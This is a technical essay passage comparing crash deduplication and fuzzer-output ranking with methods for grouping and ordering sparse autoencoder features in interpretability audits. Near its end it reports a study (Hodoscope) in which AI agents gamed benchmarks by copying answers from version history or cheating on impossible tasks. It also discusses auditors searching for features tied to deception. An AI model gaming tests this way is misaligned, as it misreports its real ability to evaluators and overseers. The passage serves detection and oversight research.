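One measure of duplication compares the tokens on which two features activate. It is 1 if the features activate on exactly the same tokens and 0 if they share none. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses a related measure that also counts the strength of each activation, and proves that it is independent of decoder similarity. Two features' decoder vectors can point the same way even if the features never activate together, and in unrelated directions even if they always do.

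Researchers can also compare what two features do to the model's output. One way is to measure each feature's effect on ordinary text. Suppose a fixed matrix $\mathbf{A}$ approximates how a small change in the activations changes the output. The similarity of the two effects is then

$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\cos(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{A}\mathbf{d}_j), \qquad \rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}},$$

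where $\rho_{ij}$ is the activation similarity from *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*. Two features with identical directions therefore score 0 if they are never active together. The other way is to switch on each feature in the same prompts, whether or not it would normally be active there. That separates what a feature does from when it does it, which makes it more useful for grouping.

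The last test compares machine-written labels. It is easy to run once the labels exist, but it repeats the labelling model's mistakes. That model can give different features the same vague label, or give duplicates labels that sound different. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, label similarity was only loosely related to decoder similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

| Test | What it misses | Closest method for crashes |
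|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | When each feature is active | Stack hash |
| Shared tokens | What each feature does; copies that divide the tokens between them | Comparing whole runs |
| Effect on output | Different features that push the output the same way | Patching the program and rerunning |
| Label | Anything the labelling model missed | Syzbot's crash titles |

Decoder similarity resembles a stack hash because both are quick to compute and neither captures how the program reached the crash or what made the feature activate. The output test comes closest to identifying a root cause because it changes a feature and observes the effect on the model's output. It is still weaker evidence of duplication than a single patch that fixes two crashes, since different features can have the same effect. For example, a feature for Paris landmarks and one for French politics might both make the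 word "Paris" more likely, and a reviewer would want to see both.

### Two features with a cosine of 0.92

Suppose the decoder directions of two features have a cosine of 0.92. In a sample of ten million tokens, one feature activates on 1,000 tokens and the other on 900, and 20 of those tokens are the same. A tool that merges everything above 0.9 would show a reviewer only one of the two. But their Jaccard overlap is

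$$\frac{20}{1{,}000 + 900 - 20} = \frac{20}{1{,}880} \approx 1.1\%.$$

Copies would share most of their tokens. For example, 850 shared tokens would give an overlap of 81%. But these features are probably still related, since two independent features this rare would share about 0.09 tokens on average. The most likely explanation is that the SAE has split one concept into two features, which add nearly the same vector in different contexts. A reviewer should read texts that activate each feature before deciding whether the difference matters.

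*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a real pair like this in an SAE with 65,536 features for the small model Pythia-160M. One feature activates on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their cosine similarity is 0.74, but they activate on 316 and 57 tokens and share only seven, which is 1.9% of the tokens that activate either feature.

The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations at the end of 18 prompts where neither feature was active, such as "The strategy's main". Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its score by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, compared with about 0.11 for two unrelated directions. The two features' effects across the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.94, but this is weak evidence, because any two lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. The test also covered only one word,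 which the researchers chose after exploring the features' effects.

### How many features have a near copy

In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on GPT-2 small and counted the features that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another feature. An ordinary TopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest activations on each token, had essentially none.

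The share was 5% to 10% in their own design, the Switch SAE, which consists of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and sends each token to only one of them. A concept that occurs in text sent to different experts needs a copy in each. These copies can never activate on the same token, so their Jaccard overlap is zero even if they represent the same concept.

Changing the design can remove most of these copies. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, use the same 0.9 threshold. They send each token to at least two experts, whose features then compete to be active, and they also change the encoder. Together, these changes reduced redundancy by 99% compared with earlier multi-expert designs.

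Deduplication therefore saves far less work for features than for crashes, at least in ordinary SAEs of this size. Perfect grouping would have left only nine cxxfilt crashes to read, whereas merging features above 0.9 in the TopK SAE would have removed almost nothing. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is more than a thousand times bigger and may contain more near copies. But to shorten the list much, a tool probably has to group features that are related but not duplicates.

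A lower threshold also includes such related features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined pairs of features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in five families of SAEs, and compared the tokens that activated each feature in a pair. It left out features that activated fewer than 20 times.

| Activation pattern | Definition | Pairs with cosine of 0.7 or more | Comparable pairs below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
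| Near copies | Each feature shares at least 80% of its tokens with the other | 30% | 2% |
| One inside the other | One shares at least 80% of its tokens, the other at most 60% | 15% | 1% |
| Mostly separate | Overlap of at most 10%, and neither shares more than 20% | 22% | 80% |
| Partial overlap | Everything else | 33% | 17% |

If a tool merged every pair above 0.7 and showed only one feature from each pair, about 70% of its merges would join features that are not near copies. A search by direction alone would also miss some pairs of features that activate on nearly the same tokens, as the last column shows.

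In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found a much closer link between direction and activation. Among pairs of features with a cosine above 0.5, similarity of direction explained 87% of the variation in similarity of activation. But each pair came from two different SAEs, and the same feature can easily appear in both. Within one SAE, training for sparsity discourages exact copies, because one feature can replace two that always activate together. A high cosine is therefore better evidence of duplication between SAEs than within one.

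### Searching 11.7 million features

The 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary form about 7 × 10¹³ pairs. Storing a two-byte cosine similarity for each pair would take about 137 terabytes, but a single graphics processor doing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could compute them all in about half an hour if each direction had 4,096 numbers. Running tests on the model's output for every pair is impractical, because at a millisecond each they would take more than 2,000 years.

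Nearest-neighbour search keeps only the few features most similar to each one. With ten neighbours per feature, at most 117 million pairs remain, nearly 600,000 times fewer than if every pair were compared. Researchers can then compare the tokens for these pairs and run the output test only on the pairs that matter most.

An approximate search also skips most of the cosine calculations. It might sort the feature directions into 3,400 clusters of about 3,400 each, then compare each feature with the 3,400 cluster centres and with the members of the ten nearest clusters. That takes about 4.4 × 10¹¹ comparisons, roughly 150 times fewer than comparing every pair. The search can miss a neighbour in a cluster it skipped, so researchers should check a sample of features against the full dictionary.

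*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another shortcut while training an SAE. It shuffles the SAE's 65,536 features, divides them into eight blocks and looks for neighbours only within each block. Any given pair has a one-in-eight chance of landing in the same block, which is enough during training because the features are reshuffled repeatedly. The method would not help with a one-off search, because finding 93% of the pairs would take 20 shuffles, or two and a half times the work of comparing every pair once.

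No single threshold suits every SAE. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B after looking at their data. Researchers could instead set the threshold using pairs known to be different, as Mu and colleagues did for kernel crashes. The threshold needs to be strict because, with about 68 trillion unrelated pairs, even a false positive rate of one in a billion would join about 68,000 of them.

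### Splitting, absorption and composition

Many of the related features in a dictionary come from the pressure for sparsity.

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, which split into features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text in a larger dictionary. Splitting can also remove the general feature. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

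In feature absorption, the general feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the tokens it should cover. A feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. Jin and colleagues show why training favours this. Suppose an SAE needs an activation of 3 from "starts with S" and 4 from "short", and the two directions are at right angles. The sparsity penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature that points in the combined direction reconstructs the token equally well with an activation of only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Training favours absorption in a TopK SAE for a similar reason, because the SAE can use one active feature instead of two.

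Absorption can badly mislead an auditor. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception, but a separate feature activates in its place when the deception concerns test results. The texts that activate the general feature would fit its label without revealing the exception. To find such exceptions, Barez and colleagues recommend training a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept directly from the model's activations. Researchers then look for tokens where the probe responds strongly and the general feature doesn't, while another active feature points in the probe's direction.

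Composition is when one feature represents a combination of ideas that could have had separate features. Leask and colleagues describe a small dictionary with three features for colours and three for shapes, which represents a blue square with two active features. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with one.

Composed features cause trouble for any tool that groups features by direction. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and contribute equally to "blue square", then "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. At a threshold of 0.7, a tool that follows every link would join "blue" to "square" through "blue square", although the two have nothing in common. If a dictionary contained all 15 colour, shape and combined features, the tool would put them all in one group.

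### Larger dictionaries do not settle on one set

If SAEs kept finding the same features as they grew, researchers could treat a large enough dictionary as the standard and merge any remaining duplicates into it. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between GPT-2 small dictionaries that ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

One test for duplicates is to add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the feature has contributed something new. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and is now adding it twice. In one experiment, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, while closer ones tended to make it worse.

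One new feature in the 1,536-feature dictionary responded to the phrase "make sure". The most similar features in the 768-feature dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. When the new feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary had no feature for the phrase, so its features cannot simply be coarse versions of those in the larger one.

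But the larger dictionary's features are not basic units either. The researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The meta-SAE expressed each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

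To check that such breakdowns made sense, they gave GPT-4o mini descriptions of the entries and asked which of five features the entries came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so the entries account for only part of what the features represent.

The dictionaries in this study are small, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test any as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. In their experiments, growing a dictionary from hundreds of features to tens of thousands both added information and recombined what was already there. The results give no reason to think this process stops at some larger size.

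### Training that leaves fewer relatives

Some researchers change how SAEs are trained instead of grouping features afterwards. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) train SAEs to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations at one layer. One version, which also kept the activations in later layers close to normal, had about 15,000 live features. An ordinary SAE had about 26,000 and preserved the predictions slightly less well. Some of its extra features probably mark distinctions that the model doesn't use in its predictions.

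More recent methods are designed to prevent splitting and absorption directly. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the activations on its own, so training favours keeping broad features in it. OrtSAE penalises features whose decoder directions are too similar.

Jin and colleagues designed C2R to make splitting expensive. For each feature $i$ and its nearest neighbour $j$, it adds the penalty

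$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)^2\left(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2 + \|\mathbf{z}_j\|_2\right),$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ lists the activations of feature $i$ over a whole batch of tokens. (If the cosine is negative, the penalty is zero.) Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 100 tokens, so the length of its list is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If it splits into two features with 50 tokens each, the lengths add up to $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. The usual sparsity penalty would be 100 in both cases, so it gives no reason to keep the feature whole.

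They compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features, training each SAE five times.

| Training method | Average cosine to nearest neighbour | Absorption rate | Features needed to detect a first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.33 | 19% | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.19 | 4% | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.10 | 8% | 1.06 |
| C2R | 0.10 | 7% | 1.04 |

The low cosines for OrtSAE and C2R are unsurprising, since both methods penalise similar directions. The fall in absorption is better evidence because neither method trains on that measure. The evidence on splitting is weak, because even BatchTopK needed barely more than one feature per letter and its results varied by about 0.07 between runs. Matryoshka reduced absorption most, but its SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly less well.

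These methods are worth considering for a team that trains its own dictionary, but they don't help with existing dictionaries. They could also push apart features that should be close. Jin and colleagues warn that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. For an auditor, those features might be the ordinary and dangerous versions of the same idea.

### Is there a true set of features?

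If a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, correct deduplication produces one group per feature. The theory behind C2R assumes an ideal direction for each feature and treats departures from it as errors. An early conjecture about SAEs was that a big enough dictionary would find the true features.

To find a stable core of features, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with about 65,000 features, kept those that contributed most to the model's predictions, and repeated the process for seven cycles. The last two selections had 197 features in common. But they had copied the selected features' encoder weights into each new cycle and frozen them, so survival does not mean that training found the same features independently.

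Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can find a single correct set of features, and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. For example, someone checking whether a model knows any chemistry needs one broad group, while someone checking what it knows about a particular nerve agent needs that compound kept separate from the rest.

The failure to converge in their experiments is weak evidence that no true set of features exists, because an SAE can miss a set that certainly exists. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports tests on artificial data built from 256 known features. With the best of five sparsity penalties in one setting, the SAE recovered an average of 23 of them at a cosine of 0.9 or more. Other kinds of SAE might do better, and real activations may be easier or harder.

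The same result is discouraging for anyone hoping to recover the true set of features by deduplicating, since a real model has no known list, like the 256 features here, to check against. Barez and colleagues mention fine-tuning the language model together with its SAE as a workaround, so that the directions hardly overlap and each activation has a unique description. However, those descriptions apply to the altered model, and an auditor usually has to assess the original.

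For triage, it is safer to choose how finely to group features based on the question being studied. Barez and colleagues likewise advise presenting an SAE's features as one valid approximation and reporting the rate of duplication alongside the usual quality measures.

### What a wrong merge costs

Engineers can tolerate some merging of distinct bugs because a hidden bug tends to resurface when they rerun the saved inputs after a fix. A hidden feature doesn't resurface this way, because reading a feature doesn't change the model or the dictionary. If a tool groups 50 features and one is different, a reviewer who opens one at random has a 2% chance of seeing the different one. If the tool always shows the most typical feature, the chance is close to zero, and rerunning it will produce the same group with the same feature on top.

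A missed feature is also harder to notice than a missed bug. A program with an unfixed bug may crash again in use, and someone will report it, but a feature that responds to a rare form of deception may do nothing visible until the deception happens.

Researchers can get part of what the rerun provides by using the representative's label. After someone has read and labelled the representative, a language model can use the label to predict where each other member activates. Researchers should remove the members whose activations it predicts badly. This test will miss any difference that the label is too vague to express, so the label should be as specific as the texts allow.

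A very strict threshold would avoid most wrong merges, but it would also leave most of the findings unmerged. Reviewing a million extra groups at one minute each would take more than eight working years.

### Nested groups instead of a flat list

A flat list either merges two features or presents them as unrelated, while nested groups can show how similar they are. A broad group can contain smaller groups of similar features, which in turn contain near copies. A reviewer reads one or two features from each broad group and opens the smaller groups only where the subject matters. Wrong merges still happen, but the reviewer can still see the merged features one level down.

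| Level | Possible rule | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Average cosine of at least 0.5 | A few varied members |
| Close relatives | Every pair has a cosine of at least 0.7 | One member for each activation pattern |
| Near copies | Cosine of at least 0.9, and each shares at least 80% of its tokens | One member |

These thresholds are starting points and need adjusting for each SAE. Under these rules, the two features with a cosine of 0.92 would count as close relatives but not near copies, so a reviewer who opened their group would see both. Checking the similarity of every pair in a group, or at least the average, also stops a tool from joining "blue" to "square" through a chain of links. A composed feature such as "blue square" belongs with both colours and shapes, so the tool should let a feature appear in more than one family.

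The activation patterns in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* are the most direct evidence for nesting. Of the pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7, 15% had one feature whose activations fell largely within the other's, and 33% overlapped partially. A flat list can't represent either relationship well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the mostly separate pairs, mixed with pairs whose directions were unrelated, without saying which were which. The model consistently identified two branches of one idea in 16% of the pairs with similar directions and 3% of the unrelated ones. One such pair had a feature for "they" and another for "he" and "she". For about half of all the pairs, the model had too little text to judge.

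Clusters of decoder directions provide some further support. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped similar directions in published SAEs and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation in each group. The typical group had 2.18 features per dimension for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. Some of this comes from the 80% cutoff, since evenly spread directions would still give a ratio of about 1.25 to 1.5. GPT-2's ratio is well above that range, but Mistral-7B's is only a little above it.

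Nesting features doesn't settle which ones at the bottom are duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) built hierarchies from SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO. About 1,700 features for CLIP and 700 for DINO had a Jaccard overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Most of these were at the lower levels, where it was hard to tell very similar features from redundant ones. None of these studies measured whether reviewers find more with nested groups than with a flat list. A team could test this by hiding a few known features in a dictionary's groups and timing how long reviewers take to find them with each layout.

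## Putting distinct findings first

Even after grouping, there may be more groups than anyone has time to open, so the order of the list matters. Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013), in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, named this the fuzzer taming problem. A tool should rank a large collection of bug-triggering tests so that tests for different bugs come early. Tests for known bugs that developers don't want to see again should come late.

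If the collection contains ten new bugs, a perfect ranking shows a different one in each of the first ten places. The tool only has to put one test for each bug near the top, and doesn't have to sort every other test into the right bucket.

Known bugs are part of the problem because large projects leave many bugs unfixed. In November 2012, the C compiler GCC had 2,403 open bugs of at least normal severity, and the median one was well over two years old. A fuzzer that triggers some of these will keep reporting them. Chen and colleagues knew of several compiler developers in industry who had stopped using the fuzzer Csmith because sorting through its output was no longer worth their time.

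### Furthest point first

Their solution uses an ordering called furthest point first (FPF). It needs a distance $d$ between any two tests, which should be small if the tests probably share a bug. The tool puts one test on the list, then keeps adding the test that is least like everything already there. If $L$ is the list so far, the next test is

$$\arg\max_{x \notin L}\; \min_{y \in L}\, d(x, y).$$

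The tool finds each remaining test's distance to its nearest neighbour on the list, then picks the test with the largest distance.

Suppose the tests are the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30 on a line, and the tool starts at 0. The table gives each remaining point's distance to the nearest point on the list.

| On the list | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 30 | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
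| 0, 30 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | – | 11 |
| 0, 30, 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 2 |

The points form three groups (0 to 2, 10 to 11, and 30 alone), and the first three picks include one from each. A random order would do this only 30% of the time. The point at 30 comes second even though it has no neighbors. This helps with rare bugs, because a bug triggered by one test can rank as high as a bug triggered by thousands.

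FPF also takes little computation. The tool stores each test's distance to its nearest neighbour on the list, so after adding a test it only has to check whether that test is closer.

### Eleven bugs in fifteen tests

Chen and colleagues tried FPF on old versions of GCC and SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. A few days of fuzzing each program produced 3,799 failing tests for GCC, caused by 46 bugs, and 2,603 for SpiderMonkey, caused by 28. Some of the GCC tests crashed the compiler, and others triggered wrong-code bugs, in which the compiled program gives wrong answers.

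To find which bug each test triggered, the researchers tried to build 74 patched versions of the software, each with a single bug fixed. A test belongs to the bug whose fix changes its result. This worked for only some bugs, because some official patches changed tens of thousands of lines and others only hid the fault. As a fallback, they sorted tests by the revision that stopped the failure, then inspected them by hand.

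They reduced every test before ranking it and removed any that had become identical.

| Failures | Tests found | Left after reduction | Bugs | Speed-up in seeing every bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC crashes | 2,501 | 704 | 11 | 32-fold |
| GCC wrong code | 1,298 | 1,275 | 35 | 2.6-fold |
| SpiderMonkey | 2,603 | 1,749 | 28 | 4.6-fold |

They measured the rankings with discovery curves, which plot the number of different bugs a reader has seen against the number of tests read. The curve for a perfect ranking climbs by one bug per test until no bugs are left, while a run of repeats flattens the curve. For the six points above, the FPF curve goes 1, 2, 3 and then stays at 3. The baseline was the average of 10,000 random orders.

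A developer who read the first 15 ranked SpiderMonkey tests would see 11 bugs, compared with about five in random order. This is more relevant to daily work than the speed-ups in the table, which apply only if someone reads until every bug has appeared. For GCC's wrong-code bugs, that would take 460 tests in ranked order or 1,204 in random order. Regehr, one of the researchers, writes in *Fuzzers Need Taming* that he expects people to read perhaps 10 or 15.

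The 32-fold figure comes from the easiest case, GCC's crash bugs. The 11 bugs produced 11 different error messages, which matched the bugs almost one to one, so nearly any sensible distance measure worked. Developers could have found most of these bugs by sorting the messages.

FPF also beat clustering on all three sets. The researchers grouped the tests with the X-means algorithm, took the most central test from each cluster and ranked the clusters by how compact and isolated they were. Clustering always missed at least three of the SpiderMonkey bugs and at least 15 of the wrong-code bugs. It was also slower, taking 17 minutes with one of the distances for wrong-code bugs, compared with four seconds for FPF.

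The researchers attribute this to fuzzing producing many bugs that only one or two tests trigger, while clustering algorithms tend to assume there won't be so many tiny clusters. FPF makes no assumption about cluster size. Regehr acknowledges that another clustering method might do better.

### Reducing the tests first

Reduction shrank a typical SpiderMonkey test from about 100 kilobytes to 68 bytes. When Chen and colleagues ranked the original tests instead of the reduced ones, the benefit almost disappeared. With 19 of the 27 distances they tried, the overall discovery curve was worse than for random order. Even with the best distance for finding every bug, it took 2,276 of the 2,603 tests to find them all. The original tests contained so much irrelevant code that the distances mostly measured differences in that code.

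But reducing the tests left 23% of the SpiderMonkey tests triggering a different bug, a problem called bug slippage, compared with about 1% of GCC's wrong-code tests and only one of its 2,501 crashing tests. The researchers suspect that SpiderMonkey suffered more because it had many bugs in basic language features. As a test shrinks, it is more likely to trigger one of these by accident, and the reduction tool then preserves the new failure.

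If reducing the only test for a rare bug makes it trigger a common bug instead, no ranking of the reduced tests can recover the rare one. Engineers should therefore keep the original tests and rerun them after each fix.

Reduction can matter less with a different measure of distance. Zhou and colleagues compare failures by the compiler change that introduced them, and they also used FPF to order their tests. On unreduced programs, the first 100 tests revealed 21 bugs in their order and ten in random order.

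### Pushing known bugs down the list

To show developers new bugs before repeats of known ones, the tool starts the list with tests they have already labelled, instead of one arbitrary test. FPF then picks the test furthest from the labelled tests. In the number-line example, if developers already know the bugs behind 0 and 10, the list starts with those two points, and the tool picks 30 first and leaves 1, 2 and 11 until last.

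Chen and colleagues treated half of the SpiderMonkey bugs as known and started the list with up to five tests for each. On average over 100 random choices of known bugs, FPF found new bugs faster with these examples than without them. The examples also helped with GCC, though somewhat less for wrong-code bugs.

Starting the ranking from known findings moves similar ones down the list. This is safer than deleting them, because a new bug that looks like an old one can still be found if someone reads far enough.

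### Better distances

Chen and colleagues tried dozens of distances. Some compared the text of the tests or the error messages, and others compared which functions or lines of the compiler had run. Text and error messages together worked best for crashes and for SpiderMonkey, while the functions that had run worked best for finding all the wrong-code bugs. But they could tell which distance was best only because they already knew which bug each test triggered. Holmes and Groce point out in *Using mutants to help developers distinguish and debug (compiler) faults* that a developer with new failures doesn't know this and would have to guess which distance to use.

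One proposed distance, meant for every case, uses mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change, such as a deleted statement. If the same mutant stops two tests from failing, the tests probably share a bug. The distance is the number of mutants that fix only one of the tests, divided by the number that fix at least one. For example, if mutants A and B fix one test and mutants A, C and D fix the other, three of the four mutants fix only one test, so the distance is 0.75.

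A mutant doesn't have to be a real fix for this to work. Some mutants turn off an optimisation, and a few turn off all of them and so repair almost every test. In the GCC data, about 39% of all pairs of tests shared a bug, compared with 68.5% of pairs where a mutant repaired both tests and 19% where it repaired only one.

On SpiderMonkey, the first 12 tests in the new ranking revealed 12 different bugs. Overall, the ranking was only slightly better than the best of the 2013 rankings, but Holmes and Groce could choose it without knowing which tests revealed which bugs. The method takes a lot of computation, though. They generated 377,679 mutants of GCC, and only 3,232 of them repaired any test without breaking others.

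They also suggest reading until five to ten tests in a row reveal no new bug. At that point, it makes more sense to fix some of the bugs, rerun the tests and rank what is left.

Another way to improve the distance is to use the intermediate tests that reduction produces before the smallest one. Pei, Christi and colleagues, in *Taming a Fuzzer Using Delta Debugging Trails*, kept up to ten of these for each SpiderMonkey test and averaged the distances between them. The new ranking found more bugs early on but fell behind later.

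Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Compiler Bug De-duplication via Three-Dimensional Analysis*, instead measure distance using only the parts of the test, the optimisations and the compiler functions that seem to cause the failure. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with their own and the 2013 one on the 29 GCC bugs from their bisection experiment. All the rankings used FPF.

| Distance based on | Bugs seen in the first 100 tests | Tests needed to see all 29 |
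|---|---|---|
| Functions that ran (Chen and colleagues) | 22 | 490 |
| Likely causes in test, optimisations and functions (Yang and colleagues) | 25 | 453 |
| Date of the change that introduced the failure | 24 | 1,027 |
| The same date plus optimisations (Zhou and colleagues) | 27 | 176 |

The choice of distance measure matters little to someone who reads 100 tests but a lot to someone who wants to find every bug. The last few bugs are the hardest to find because, under a poor measure, their tests look similar to tests for bugs already on the list.

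### Ordering features the same way

No published study appears to have ordered SAE features with FPF, so this example is hypothetical. A team would choose a distance measure between features, start the list with features it already understands, and read the rest in the order FPF produces.

Suppose the distance between two features is one minus the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The team already understands a feature for French and another for insults, and has four features left to read. Two of those four, one for skipped software tests and one for failed software tests, have a cosine similarity of 0.90.

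| Feature | Highest cosine with a known feature | Distance at the start | Distance after the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec French | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sarcasm | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Failed software tests | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Skipped software tests | 0.15 | 0.85 | Already picked |

The team reads about skipped tests first. That moves failed tests from second place to last, so sarcasm comes next, followed by Quebec French.

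The computation is manageable even for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Picking 6,000 of its 11.7 million live features, about as many as a team could skim in 100 hours, would take about 7 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, roughly a thousandth of the number needed to compare every pair.

Choosing the distance is harder. In the ordinary SAE that Jin and colleagues measured, the average feature had a cosine of only 0.33 with its nearest neighbour. Almost every feature is therefore far from every other by direction, so FPF has little basis for choosing among them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* also points out that the rest of the model can change the angle between two directions, so two features that look unrelated in the dictionary may have similar effects on the output.

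Still, a feature far from the known ones can add new information. Leask and colleagues in effect performed the first step of this method when they compared a dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768. The larger dictionary had 657 features unlike any in the smaller one, and on average these carried information that the smaller one lacked.

### Rare bugs and meaningless features

Furthest point first (FPF) favours outliers. Among crashes, outliers are often rare bugs, since an oracle has already confirmed that every test fails. No such check exists for sparse autoencoder features, so an outlier may just be noise.

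Suppose the six points on the line are meaningful features, and the dictionary also contains three meaningless ones at 50, 75 and 100. Starting from 0, the order begins 0, 100, 50, 75, 30, 11. The reviewer reads all three meaningless features before reaching a second meaningful group. A reviewer who stops after several features in a row without a new idea might never reach that group.

Some evidence suggests that real outliers are often like this. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained SAEs from different random seeds and looked for features that appeared in only some of them. Features found in fewer SAEs had machine-written labels that scored lower on average, although some unmatched features scored well.

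A distance based on activations can also make rarely active features look novel, because they have few chances to overlap with others. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features counted as novel by their activations had median activation rates of 0.8% to 1.0%, compared with at least 2.5% for the rest. This difference seemed to explain much of the apparent novelty.

Outliers can also be part of something real, such as the recurring subspaces that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. A reviewer might learn more from reading several features in the same subspace together than from reading only the most isolated one.

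The closest published test of FPF outside software bugs shows how much outliers can matter. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, ranked the actions of AI agents, such as running a command or editing a file, to help people find misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Their tool has a language model summarise each action in general terms, converts the summaries to embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map. It then picks the action with the highest value of

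$$w_i \cdot \min_{j \in L} d(i, j),$$

where the weight $w_i$ is high if action $i$ lies in a part of the map where the group under review has many more actions than the comparison groups. A group might be one model's actions on a benchmark, compared with those of other models.

The researchers recorded how far down the list the first confirmed misbehaviour appeared, averaged over ten runs. In two of the benchmarks, Commit0 and SWE-bench, agents had looked up the answers in a project's version history. In the third, ImpossibleBench, they could pass only by cheating.

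| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| FPF by distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| FPF favouring crowded parts of the map | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| FPF favouring differences between groups | 1 | 4 | 3 |

FPF by distance alone did worse on average than random order on all three benchmarks, although its results varied widely between runs. Most unusual actions were harmless, and the misbehaviour formed clusters. The weighted version found a previously unreported problem in Commit0. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

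The summaries served a similar purpose to test-case reduction. When the tool compared the raw text of actions instead, the first misbehaviour on SWE-bench appeared in 31st place rather than third. Researchers who compare features by their activating texts would probably also need to remove irrelevant context first.

Weights could make FPF more useful for features too. A team could give a feature more weight if it recurs in a second SAE, or if it is much more active on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones. But a weight that favours crowded areas would lower the ranking of an isolated feature for a rare kind of deception. Zhong and colleagues similarly warn that misbehaviour that occurs in only one run may not form a visible cluster.

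For now, FPF seems best suited to features that have passed the screening checks, because an outlier among them is more likely to be meaningful. A team that reserves a third of its reading for unexplained features should choose those features another way, because FPF would tend to put noise first.

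## Ranking features and circuits by what they affect

FPF puts dissimilar findings first, but it doesn't measure how much each one matters. Security engineers therefore also rank crashes by severity, roughly the harm an attacker could do with the bug. Interpretability researchers have no agreed severity scale for features, so they use substitutes, and they have compared only a few of these with picking features at random.

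### What makes a crash severe

Severity rules usually start with the type of error. Writing outside a block of memory is worse than reading outside it, because an attacker who can write may be able to take over the program. The size of the access also matters. On a security mailing list, Friesenhahn (2019) argued that most detections by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, don't deserve an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. His example was a heap overflow that reads a single byte. Another participant, Alexander Potapenko, replied that the service's reports already include enough information to compute a score, such as the access size and whether it was a read or a write.

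Microsoft's !exploitable, one of the first tools of this kind according to Manès and colleagues, sorts crashes into four classes from "exploitable" to "not likely exploitable". A crash on an illegal instruction goes in the top class, on the assumption that an attacker steered the program there, while a division by zero goes in the bottom one. When the class is uncertain, the tool assigns the more severe one.

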